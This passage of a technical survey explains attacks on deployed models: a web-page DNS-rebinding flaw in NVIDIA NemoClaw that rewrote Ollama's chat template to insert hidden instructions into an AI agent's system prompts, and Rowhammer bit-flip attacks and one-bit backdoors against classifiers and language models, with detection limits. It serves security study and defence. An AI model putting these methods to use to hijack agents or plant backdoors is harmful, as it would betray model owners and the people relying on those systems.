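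Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite two cases of attackers using this route, malicious releases of the Python AI packages LiteLLM in March 2026 and Lightning in April. Both releases stole credentials but did not change models. Stealthium's sensor links each piece of GPU work to the Python code that requested it, but in October the company still described its detection of the weight changes themselves as ongoing research.

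### A web page that changed a model's behaviour

CVE-2026-65105, a flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in August 2026, let researchers change a model's behaviour remotely. NVIDIA's NemoClaw tool runs an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can do to the user's computer. The agent's language model can run on the same computer under Ollama, a popular program for serving models locally. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that an attacker could take control of Ollama if the user visited a malicious web page.

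Ollama has no password. By default, it accepts connections only from its own machine and rejects browser requests addressed to an unfamiliar site name. The sandbox could not reach it that way, so NemoClaw set Ollama to listen on every network connection, which also turns off the site-name check. This exposed Ollama to a known attack called DNS rebinding. The attacker's web address points first to the attacker's server and then, once the page has loaded, to the victim's own computer. The browser treats both as the same site and lets the page send commands to Ollama. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) says Ollama had added the site-name check after researchers reported the same attack in 2024.

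Itach and Luz changed the chat template and left the weights alone. The template is a short piece of text that Ollama uses to combine a conversation's messages into the single text the model reads. They first considered changing the model's stored system prompt, its standing instructions, but the agent sends its own, which replaces the stored one. The template applies to every message, including the agent's system prompt. Their version worked like the original but added a hidden instruction to every system message.

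In the demonstration, the agent answered a simple request normally. The researchers then opened the malicious page and repeated the request, and the answer contained a marker they had planted. The change affected all later conversations and every program that used the model, but the model's name and size stayed the same. Luz told The Hacker News that the team had tested the full attack on macOS with the Firefox browser. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August. Itach and Luz have a commercial interest, since their employer, Oasis Security, sells protection for the accounts that AI agents use. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) reports that another security company, Cyera, had agreed in July to buy Oasis.

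The attack left the weights unchanged, so hashing them would not have detected it. Hashing the template would have, but only if the owner had recorded the original hash and checked against it. Code signing would not have caught the attack because NemoClaw, Ollama and the browser were all genuine programs. CFI would also have missed it, because Ollama changed the template through a function that exists for that purpose. The case resembles the 2005 attack on Null HTTPD, in which changing a directory name let the attacker use a working server against its owner, but here the attacker did not need a memory error.

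The patch closed the route to Ollama. On macOS and Linux, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama on an address that only the same machine can reach, which also switches the site-name check back on. The sandbox connects through a separate program that demands a secret token. Sources differ on when this happened:

- stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), which reproduces the public record of the flaw, lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected.
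- NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* describes the new arrangement in its edition for version 0.0.31.
- Luz named version 0.0.35 as the one that fixed macOS and Linux.

The restriction came later on Windows, where NVIDIA's guide for version 0.0.35 still had Ollama listening on every connection. By late November, NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama* described the same restriction for Windows, and NemoClaw now refuses to use a Windows copy of Ollama that accepts an unfamiliar site name. These changes limit who can reach the server but do not compare the template with an original, so a template that an attacker had altered before the update would presumably stay altered until the owner replaced it.

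The official description understates the problem. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and named information leaks and loss of service as the possible results, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The public record lists the effect on integrity (unauthorised changes to data) as "none", so an administrator who relied on it would have had no reason to check whether the model had changed.

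### Whether such access already gives the attacker everything

The attack by Costales and colleagues gives the attacker no access that an administrator lacks. An administrator can already read every file, replace any program or switch the machine off, so the ability to edit weights adds no power. The best defence is to keep such attackers out.

An attacker who replaces a program leaves instructions that an analyst can eventually read. Malware that patches weights can delete itself afterward, and an analyst cannot tell what the patch is for by reading the changed weights. If the owner has a good copy of the model, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly which ones changed. In that case, Costales and colleagues' argument that the victim might never learn exactly what a patch does is probably too strong. Finding the trigger is harder. The owner of the PDF classifier could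 identify the ten altered weights and still not know which malicious files it had let through.

Stealth of this kind has a cost for the attacker, because a change that exists only in memory disappears when the program restarts.

| Attack | After a restart | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights patched in a running process | gone, unless the malware runs again | memory, and any log of one program writing to another |
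| Subnet replacement in the model file | still there | the altered file |
| Subnet replacement during loading | returns while the interception is in place | memory, and the intercepting code |
| Rank-one edit by a malicious library | returns each time the library runs | GPU memory, and the library on disk |
| Changed template in Ollama | still there | the stored template |

An investigator who restarts the machine before saving its memory therefore removes the first attack and most of the evidence of it. Compromised firmware or an attached device could make the same change without leaving malware on the host.

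The objection fails for NemoClaw. That attacker had no account on the victim's computer and could not run programs on it outside the browser. Control of Ollama let them delete models or use the GPU, but not read the owner's source code. However, the agent may have permission to use code repositories, cloud services and internal tools. By altering the stored template, the attacker can direct the agent and so influence systems they could not otherwise reach. The sandbox protects the computer from the agent but does not cover the accounts the agent is allowed to use.

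The PDF classifier is a milder example of the same effect. If it runs on a mail server, an attacker who controls that server may not control the computers behind it. The attacker can still reach people who trust the classifier by making it pass files the attacker chooses.

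## A few chosen bits that ruin a classifier

Malware with administrator privileges can rewrite any number of weights, but a co-tenant using Rowhammer can flip only a few bits, and the memory chip largely determines which ones. The harm those flips can do depends on how much the network relies on individual bits. Researchers long had reason to think it relies on them very little, because engineers routinely delete many of a trained network's weights or round them coarsely, and accuracy falls only gradually.

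### From one bias to every bit

*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes two early attacks. The first changes a single bias, a stored number that the network adds to a result whatever the input is. In the last layer, each class has its own bias. Suppose a classifier scores an image 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", and picks the highest. Adding 10 to the bias for "ship" raises the ship score to 11, and the network will classify almost every image as a ship.

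The second attack is stealthier. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker searches for parameters that would make the network misclassify one chosen input, then changes only some of them to affect other inputs as little as possible.

Both attacks were theoretical. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) notes that Liu and colleagues mentioned lasers and Rowhammer as possible means but did not test any real way of causing the faults. Also, an attacker who can only flip bits cannot simply add 10 to a bias.

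In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues measured how flipping a single bit changes a network's accuracy. They tested eight small networks that read handwritten digits, flipping every bit of every parameter in turn. The same test on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so they took shortcuts with the 11 larger networks. On the five largest, they flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

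"Terminal Brain Damage" reports how flipping a single bit affected the accuracy of 19 neural networks. It defines a parameter as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In 18 of the networks, between 40% and 51% of parameters were vulnerable. Every network also had some parameters where one flip removed over 90% of its accuracy.

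Almost all of this harm came from the top exponent bit. In the 32-bit format these networks used, the exponent field of a typical weight begins with 0111. Flipping the leading 0 multiplies the weight by 2^128. The next three bits are already 1, so flipping any of them makes the weight smaller. Hong and colleagues checked the direction of the harmful flips in five networks, and none went from 1 to 0.

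Only about half the parameters were vulnerable because of a common step called ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. A huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative result, which ReLU removes. When the group trained a digit reader with a variant that lets negative results through, 99% of its parameters were vulnerable.

An attacker who cannot choose which bit to flip is much less likely to do serious damage. In VGG-16, about 42% of parameters had one bit out of 32 that caused serious damage when flipped, so a random flip does so about 1.3% of the time. Hong and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because they ignored the other bits. At that rate, around 50 random flips would give an even chance of serious damage.

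The group also estimated what Rowhammer could do, using a published database of flips other researchers had produced on 12 memory setups. They simulated a blind attacker whose flips landed anywhere in the memory of the program running VGG-16. They ran 25 trials per setup, of which an average of 15.6 caused serious damage. The attack succeeded 24 times on the setup with the most usable flips and only once on the setup with the fewest. Only six of the 300 trials crashed the program. The simulation favoured the attacker in one respect, because every flip landed in the victim's memory.

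Two further experiments confirmed that huge values cause the damage. Capping each layer's output at the largest value it normally produces cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 47% to 5% in one ImageNet classifier and from 41% to 12% in VGG-16. Converting a digit classifier to 8-bit integers, which limit how far one flip can move a weight, left it with no vulnerable parameters. Many deployed networks already used 8-bit weights, so they seemed to have this protection.

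### Ranking bits by their effect on the loss

Rakin, He and Fan showed in 2019 that 8-bit networks can also fail after a few flips if the attacker chooses flips that work together. They called their method the Bit-Flip Attack, and researchers now use that name for this whole family of attacks.

The method uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are on a batch of test inputs. Training lowers the loss and the attacker wants to raise it. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. This leads to a quick estimate for any flip:

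change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

Take a weight with a scale of 0.01, a stored value of 5 (00000101 in binary) and a gradient of −2.

| Bit flipped | Stored value | Change in weight | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| top bit, worth −128 | 5 to −123 | −1.28 | +2.56 |
| next bit, worth 64 | 5 to 69 | +0.64 | −1.28 |
| second-lowest bit, worth 2 | 5 to 7 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| lowest bit, worth 1 | 5 to 4 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

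The top bit is the best choice here. Flipping the next bit also changes the weight by a large amount, but in a direction that should improve the network's performance on these inputs. If the gradient were +2, all the signs in the last column would reverse and the attacker would not flip the top bit.

The estimate takes little computation because one pass of the calculation used in training gives the gradients of all the weights at once. But it is reliable only for small changes, because it treats the loss as changing at a constant rate, and −1.28 is a very large change for a typical weight. The attack therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist flips in each layer. It tries each of these in a copy of the network, measures the actual loss, and keeps the most harmful one. It then recalculates the gradients before looking for the next bit, because each flip alters the effect of the others.

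Rakin, He and Fan flipped bits in the stored weights of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of about 93 million reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

The faults were simulated, and the search could pick any bit in the network. The attacker also needed the exact weights and a batch of test data.

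### DeepHammer

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) used Rowhammer to carry out the attack on real memory. Their target was an 8-bit classifier running on a PC with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory. The attacking program ran on the same machine without special privileges. It could read the file that held the weights but not write to it. The operating system was up to date and isolated the two programs from each other.

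The attacker first tested its own memory to map the weak cells, whose bits Rowhammer could flip. The test took about five hours for each of the 16 banks in a memory module and found around 600,000 weak cells, or roughly one in 57,000 for a 4-gigabyte module. A search then used this map to choose the target bits. Finally, the attacker got the operating system to place the victim's data so that the target bits fell on weak cells, and flipped those bits.

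The map limits the search because the operating system hands out memory in pages of 32,768 bits. A target bit keeps its position within its page wherever the page is placed in memory, so the attacker needs a physical page with a weak cell at that position that flips in the right direction. If no such page exists, the attacker tries the next most harmful bit. DeepHammer also targets no more than one bit in any page of the model.

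The search needed between 2 and 24 bit flips for each of the 12 combinations of network and task that the group tested. The table shows five of these combinations.

| Network and task | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 2 | 72.01% | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24 | 69.52% | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| VGG-11, spoken commands | 5 | 96.36% | 3.43% | 8.33% |
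| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 93.24% | 10.82% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 21 | 90.70% | 10.92% | 10.00% |

These accuracies assume that every flip on the list succeeds. Yao and colleagues also report three hammering runs on VGG-16, with 13, 18 and 20 flips. The runs took 66 to 96 seconds and left accuracy between 10.7% and 10.9%. For every combination, Yao and colleagues report that the online part of the attack took less than ten minutes.

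On this module, the limited choice of bits made little difference. ResNet-20 needed 21 flips when the search was restricted to the map of flippable bits, and 20 when it could use any bit. The group then discarded most of the map to simulate less vulnerable memory. With only 0.1% of the flippable bits left, AlexNet and VGG-11 still fell to the level of guessing, but VGG-16 did not. ResNet-20's accuracy fell to 15.75% with 1% of the bits, and the attack on it failed with 0.1%. ResNet-20 is by far the smallest of the four models and occupies few memory pages, so the attacker has fewer chances to match a harmful bit with a weak cell.

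The group also found that unplanned bit flips made the attack less effective. More than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two weak cells, so the group had to avoid disturbing the ones it didn't want to flip.

A network damaged in this way puts nearly every input in the same class, which the attacker can choose. After 18 bit flips, ResNet-20 assigned 99.63% of test images to one chosen class. The owner of a busy service would probably notice this soon, and reloading the model from disk into fresh memory would repair it.

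Until then, the usual checks on code and files detect nothing. Comparing the weights with a good copy would reveal the flips, but checking only the most dangerous bits may not be enough. The group ran the search ten times on VGG-16, each time excluding the bits found in earlier rounds, and the later attacks did about as much damage as the first. The search could flip any remaining bit in this test, so real memory would have limited it more.

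### Simulated and physical flips

Most studies of bit-flip attacks only simulate them, for good reasons. Hong and colleagues first built their attack on a physical machine, but decided that results from their own memory chips would be hard to generalise, and used the database of 12 setups instead. DeepHammer shows that the attack works on a real machine, but that machine had very vulnerable memory of a type that was already old in 2020, so the result may not apply to other machines.

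In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many attacks that work in simulation fail on real hardware. They discuss backdoor attacks, but their objections apply equally to attacks on accuracy. Two early attacks needed 84 and 12 bit flips in a small image classifier, but were designed without considering whether those flips were possible in real memory. The paper cites an estimate that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable. The vulnerable cells also differ between chips of the same model, so a set of flips that works on one machine may be impossible on another.

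Roy and colleagues also object that a simulation changes only the chosen bits, whereas hammering a row may flip every weak cell in it. One unwanted flip in an exponent can wreck a 32-bit network that the attacker meant to alter discreetly. DeepHammer had a way to suppress such flips. Roy and colleagues instead measure all the flips that hammering causes in each page, then choose pages whose combined flips help the attack. On three DDR4 chips, their backdoor succeeded nearly 90% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs was above 83%.

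*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* estimates how much difference the need for exact bits makes. Suppose an attacker has tested m pages of memory, each cell has a probability p of being flippable, and the attack needs r exact bits, each in a different page. If the attacker divides the tested pages evenly among the bits, and few cells are flippable, the chance of finding a match for all of them is approximately

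(m × p / r)^r

One gibibyte of memory has 262,144 pages. If one cell in 100 million is flippable, the chance of matching a single exact bit is about 0.0026. An attack on one 8-bit classifier needed an average of 28 bits. If the pages are divided evenly among those bits, the chance of matching all 28 exactly is about 2 × 10^(−113). Dividing the pages this way is pessimistic, but letting each bit use any page would raise the chance only to around 10^(−72).

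The same paper reruns the older attacks on simulated memory. The original Bit-Flip Attack, which chooses its bits before checking which ones can be flipped, did not reduce any of six classifiers to guessing, even on the most vulnerable memory tested. DeepHammer chooses among the flippable bits, so many of its flips succeeded, but on the least vulnerable memory they did too little damage to reduce any of the classifiers to guessing. That memory was a severe test, with 0.01 flippable bits per million, compared with 37.4 per million on the real server used later in the paper.

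A count such as "13 flips" shows how few bits an attacker has to change to ruin the classifier. Whether anyone can flip those bits depends on the particular memory chip, so the count alone doesn't show how much danger the network is in.

### What the attacker has to know

Yao and colleagues gave two reasons for assuming that the attacker knows the weights. Many services use published models, and an attacker may be able to recover a private model's weights by measuring power use or other side effects of the computation. The first reason is stronger, and it can also apply to private models, because companies often take a public network, keep its early layers unchanged and retrain the rest for their own task. Hong and colleagues did this with two ImageNet classifiers, retraining them to recognise traffic signs and flowers. Every vulnerable parameter in the unchanged layers was still vulnerable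 in the new network, so an attacker could find it by studying the public original.

Much later work keeps the assumption. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, assume the attacker knows a language model's exact weights and shares a machine with it. Others have relaxed parts of the assumption. Galil and colleagues chose which signs to flip without data or optimisation, but still needed the weights. B3FA, an attack from 2024, works from an incomplete copy of the weights, which the attacker gets by using Rowhammer to read memory. When *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* tested B3FA with 90% of the weight bits, it reduced only one of six classifiers, a very small one, to guessing, and did so in at most 2% of runs.

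*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gray-box attack, in which the attacker has only partial knowledge of the victim, in this case the design of a language model. The attacker takes a public model with the same design, uses public data to find the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it, and looks there for large weights that receive strong signals. The attacker then flips the bits at the same locations in the victim. This avoids calculating gradients, which takes far more memory than running the model.

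In 4-bit versions of four language models, between 1 and 24 bit flips reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions to roughly the level of guessing. One flip lowered Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 39.5% to 23.5%. Flipping bits found with one set of questions also reduced accuracy on other tasks.

This is good evidence that the attacker does not need the victim's data, but weaker evidence that the attacker does not need the victim's weights. Almalky and colleagues vary the tasks and the data, but appear to choose and flip the bits in the same public models. A more direct test would be to choose the bits in one model and flip them in another that was trained separately, or at least retrained. They also report no hardware experiment, and their attack still requires flipping exact bits, which is as difficult in real memory as it was for the earlier attacks.

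*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* describes CoarseHammer, an attack that does not require the attacker to know the weights or target exact bits. It exploits the fact that "8-bit" networks are rarely 8-bit throughout. Common software keeps a few small sets of numbers in a more precise format, including the biases that Liu and colleagues attacked in 2017. In ResNet-18, one random flip among these numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights did not lower it. The more precise numbers make up less than a tenth of the parameter bits in each classifier tested, and often far less, so flips scattered over the whole network usually miss them. Hong and colleagues' 8-bit digit reader lacked this weakness because they had converted all its parameters to 8 bits.

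Since almost any flip in these numbers may help, the attacker does not need to flip particular bits. The targets also stay in the same place after retraining. The researchers tested the attack on a server whose DDR4 memory had a built-in countermeasure against Rowhammer. The attacker did not have the model file, and the system changed the layout of the victim's memory each time it loaded the model. The online attack took 24 to 32 seconds. It reduced ResNet-18's median accuracy from 95.9% to 10.1% and ResNet-50's from 96.1% to 13.4%. Guessing would score 11.2%. Four language models fell to 25% on four-option questions, the same as guessing. Fewer than 3% of attempts crashed the victim's program.

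| Attack | Needs the exact weights | Needs the victim's test data | Needs exact bits | Flips produced on real memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack (2019) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| DeepHammer (2020) | yes | yes | yes, from those the memory can flip | yes, DDR3 |
| Invisible Hands (2025) | no, uses a public model of the same design | no | yes | no |
| CoarseHammer (2026) | no | no | no | yes, DDR4 |

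CoarseHammer's attacker still has to know the network's design and influence where the operating system places its data. The target numbers must also be in ordinary memory, so the attack would not work on a chip that stores them internally.

All of these attacks require the attacker to share a machine with the victim. Newer memory makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan note that the first Rowhammer attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules, but that a later one, Phoenix, flips DDR5 bits reliably. Running a model on its own machine keeps out other tenants, but not an attacker who controls the host. Such an attacker's only reason to keep the number of flips small is to avoid being noticed.

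## One flipped bit that plants a backdoor

If a network starts putting nearly every image in one class, its owner will soon notice. A backdoored network gives its usual answers unless the trigger is present, so its accuracy changes little or not at all, and customers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to set it off. The attacker's search is harder than in DeepHammer, where the flips only had to make the network worse, because these flips must change the answers to inputs with the trigger and preserve the rest.

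### From 84 flips to ten on real memory

In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) described an early backdoor made only of bit flips. They found the values inside the network that most influence the attacker's chosen class and designed an image patch that makes those values large. They then retrained a few weights in the last layer and counted the bits that changed. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 classifier with 88 million weight bits, 84 flips sent 92% of CIFAR-10 images with the patch to the chosen class. But accuracy on images without the patch fell from 91.9% to 82.3%, and keeping it at 89.1% took 413 flips.

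*ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) searches for the most sensitive layer instead of assuming it is the last one, then changes one weight at a time. It needed 12 flips on the same network and dataset for an attack success rate above 94%, and 15 on ImageNet. The original papers on both attacks used ResNet-18, although Roy and colleagues later gave the target as ResNet-20, a much smaller network.

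These counts assume that the attacker can flip any bit. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption on real memory chips in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* and could flip only 0.036% of the cells in 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory. Assuming 34 flippable cells per page, they estimated that an attacker who needs to flip one exact bit in a page is almost certain to find a suitable page in a block of that size. The chance drops to 3% for two exact bits in the same page and to 0.003% for three.

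This rules out the method of Rakin, He and Fan, which concentrates its flips in the last layer. In ResNet-20, that layer fits in a single page. Tol and colleagues calculated that the method needed 44 flips there, but real memory would allow only one. With only that flip, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 5%.

Tol and colleagues therefore designed a backdoor with at most one flip per page, spread over all layers, and planted it with Rowhammer. They describe it as the first backdoor attack of this kind carried out end to end on real hardware. For ResNet-20, they needed to flip 10 of 2.2 million bits. The attack succeeded 92.7% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.0%. At their rate of 0.4 seconds per flip, the hammering would take about four seconds. Larger networks were harder to attack. ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, needed 1,475 flips, or about ten minutes of hammering,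 and lost seven percentage points of clean accuracy.

### Doubling one weight

In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of flips to one. Their attack, OneFlip, targets networks with 32-bit weights. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the victim's machine, knows the exact weights and has some clean images (1,024 in the tests).

The last layer of an image classifier receives a list of features, which are numbers that measure how strongly various patterns appear in the picture. Each class has one weight for every feature. To get a class's score, the network multiplies each feature by the class's weight for it and adds the results.

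OneFlip enlarges one of these weights. A network with 32-bit weights stores 0.75 as 1.5 × 2^(126 − 127), so the exponent field is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the last bit of that field changes it to 127, or 01111111, and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2^0, which is 1.5.

The larger weight has little effect when its feature is weak. Suppose the feature is 0.1 on an ordinary image and 10 on one with the trigger. The feature's weight is 0.6 for the correct class, and the flip raises its weight for the attacker's chosen class from 0.75 to 1.5. The other features together add 6 to the correct class's score and 1 to the chosen class's.

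| Image | Score of correct class | Score of chosen class before the flip | Score of chosen class after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.06 | 1.075 | 1.15 |
| With trigger | 12 | 8.5 | 16 |

The flip adds less than 0.1 to the chosen class's score on the ordinary image. On the triggered image, it raises that score from 8.5 to 16, above the correct class's 12. The attack therefore needs both the flip and the trigger. In tests on CIFAR-10, the two together sent 99.96% of images to the chosen class. The trigger alone sent 14%, and the flip alone sent 10%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

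Other bits are less useful. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.75 into about 2.5 × 10^38, which wrecks the network, while no single flip in the fraction can raise 0.75 above 0.875. Flipping a lower exponent bit leaves a typical weight below 2, so the trigger has to make the feature very strong. Li and colleagues therefore choose the weight first and then compute as faint a trigger as they can for it. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, 789 of the 5,120 weights in the last layer were suitable, meaning that one flip of this kind could raise them above 1, and every class had at least 69 such weights.

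| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

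On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a loss of 0.01 percentage points in accuracy is one extra mistake. The original CIFAR-10 classifier was not very accurate, but the attack worked just as well on a version with 94.46% accuracy.

These averages cover only targets that passed a screening on the attacker's own images. Li and colleagues dropped any weight whose flip lowered accuracy by more than 0.1%, and kept the rest only if their triggers worked on every image. A real attacker can do the same screening, so the averages are a fair measure of the attack, but the screening leaves fewer than 789 usable weights.

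The flipped bit makes a large difference to the attack's success. Li and colleagues tested whether adding a pattern to an image would work without the flip. They computed patterns meant to make the unmodified network assign any image to a chosen class, and these succeeded between 29% and 56% of the time, depending on the dataset.

### One flip on real memory

Li and colleagues found 22,918 cells they could flip in the memory of two PCs, one with DDR3 and one with DDR4. About half of these cells flip from 0 to 1, as the attack requires, and the same cells flipped again after a restart. They report flipping target bits on both types of memory. But the accuracy figures describe networks with exactly one changed bit and average over every class, so they appear to come from simulated faults.

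An attacker who needs to flip only one bit benefits most when any of several bits would work. If the two PCs had equal numbers of weak cells, spread evenly over the positions in a page, any one target bit would have about a one-in-six chance of matching a cell that flips the right way. With 20 usable targets, the chance of at least one match rises to about 97%. But a single flipped bit is also the easiest error for error-correcting memory to repair, though Li and colleagues note that such memory is still uncommon in consumer machines.

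The attacker also needs the exact weights. Li and colleagues retrained each network for five passes through its training data, then attacked it again with the old triggers, also trying the neighbouring exponent bits. The average attack success rate fell to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The group still sees a threat because the best combinations of trigger and bit succeeded about 99% of the time. But an attacker without the new weights has no obvious way to identify those combinations except by hammering the victim's memory and testing the result. Retraining is a better defence than the group suggests, provided the owner keeps the new weights private.

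The paper concludes that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get onto the same machine. Qiang Zeng, who led the research, later told SecurityWeek that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources, since large companies often publish their weights and cloud customers share hardware. Both assessments can be right, because victims differ in whether they publish their weights and share hardware.

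Zeng also expects other kinds of network to be vulnerable, but George Mason University (2025), where the group works, says the group has so far studied only image classifiers. The university gives the example of a car that drives through a stop sign, but the group tested the attack only by adding the trigger to image files.

*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) extends the one-bit backdoor to networks with integer weights. Its hardware evidence doesn't look independent, because it reports the same 22,918 flippable cells on two machines, with the same split between 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips.

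### Flips that nobody chose

To see how much unwanted flips matter, Roy and colleagues ran OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules. The share of pages with at least one weak cell was 7% on the SK Hynix module, 37% on the Micron and 61% on the Samsung. OneFlip worked well against ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module but did much worse in the other five tests.

| Network (32-bit) | Memory module | Clean accuracy, untouched | Clean accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success rate |
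|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Micron | 90.2% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-20 | Samsung | 90.2% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16 | SK Hynix | 93.3% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16 | Micron | 93.3% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16 | Samsung | 93.3% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

An owner would probably notice losses of this size. But the test may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. Roy and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and they gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same place, whereas OneFlip normally chooses which parts of the image to change. They also hammered each page long enough to flip its weak cells reliably. A more careful attacker could look for a page where the wanted cell is the only weak one, which should be easier on memory like the SK Hynix module. Even so, the results show that an attacker's plan to flip one bit is a poor guide to how many bits will change.

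The attack by Tol and colleagues also suffered from stray flips, although they had argued that these would do little harm to an 8-bit network. When Roy and colleagues ran the attack against 8-bit VGG-16 on the Micron module, they hammered 112 pages and got 3,409 flips. The attack calls for at most one flip per page, so at least 97% of these were unplanned. Clean accuracy stayed near 92%, as Tol and colleagues would have expected, but the attack success rate was only about 63%. On 8-bit ResNet-20 the backdoor mostly worked, but clean accuracy averaged 80%, about ten points below that of the unmodified network.

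Roy and colleagues' attack, ROBBIN, includes the stray flips in its plan. A search program uses the attacker's map of weak cells to test possible memory placements on a copy of the model. It keeps a placement only if the backdoor gets stronger and clean accuracy stays above a set minimum. The attacker knows the exact weights and runs code without special privileges on the same machine as the model. On a desktop PC, the attack success rate was close to 90% or higher with each of the three modules, for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The attack used 70 to 434 flips in the 8-bit networks.

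Roy and colleagues report a clean accuracy above 83%, but this is less reassuring for the attacker compared with the accuracy of the untouched networks.

| Network | Weights | Untouched | With ROBBIN's backdoor | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 90.2% | about 85% | about 5 |
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 90.7% | 85.4% on average | 5.3 |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 93.3% | above 85% | up to 8 |
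| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 93.6% | about 91.4% on average | about 2 |

The attack raised the 32-bit ResNet-20's error rate from about 10% to about 15%. An owner could detect this by running 500 labelled images through the live network and raising an alarm if accuracy falls two standard errors below normal. This test would catch a drop from 90.2% to 85% about 94% of the time, with a false alarm in roughly one test out of 40. It would be useless against the single clean flip that Li and colleagues describe. ROBBIN is stealthy only if nobody measures accuracy on the running network. That may be common, because the operator of a live service seldom knows the right answers to customers' inputs.

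Part of ROBBIN's success also comes from the trigger, a patch that covers about a tenth of the image. Without any bit flips, the patch sent 62% of images to the chosen class on an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% on a 32-bit one. Bit flips on the Micron module raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

A defender can also use the attacker's map of weak cells. Roy and colleagues tested a rule that keeps a model's weights out of every page known to have a weak cell. On the Micron module, clean accuracy returned to 91%, and the attack success rate fell to what the patch achieves alone. The rule would keep weights out of 7% of the SK Hynix module and 61% of the Samsung module. Blocking only the worst pages would exclude less memory. The group has not tested the rule against an attacker who adapts to it.

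### Scans that finish before the attack begins

Backdoor detectors were mostly designed to counter attacks on training, in which the backdoor is already present when the owner receives the model. Neural Cleanse, for example, computes a small pattern for each class that would make the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

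However good such a scan is, it can't catch a backdoor planted by a bit flip after deployment, because the model had no backdoor when it was scanned. Rakin and colleagues made this argument in 2019, and added that running these detectors continuously on a live network would take a lot of computing power. Li and colleagues make the same point about periodic checks, and note that an attacker can flip the bit between two checks.

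A later scan helps only if it examines the copy of the model in use. An auditor who suspects a problem may instead scan the copy on disk, but as Roy and colleagues point out, that copy has the clean weights. The model then passes the audit while the live network still has the backdoor.

The attack by Tol and colleagues is an exception because it flipped bits in the operating system's in-memory copy of the weights file. An auditor who reads the file on the same machine could therefore receive the backdoored weights, whose hash should not match the original's. Checking the original file on another machine would reveal nothing wrong.

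There is much less evidence on how well detectors would work on the altered network itself. Rakin, Li and Roy and their colleagues all discuss detectors, but ran none on their backdoored networks. Two other groups of tests give some indication:

- *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports running Neural Cleanse on networks with a one-flip backdoor. The pattern it computed for the target class looked much like those for the other classes on three datasets. Its supplement shows this only by displaying the patterns side by side, which is weaker evidence than a numerical comparison.
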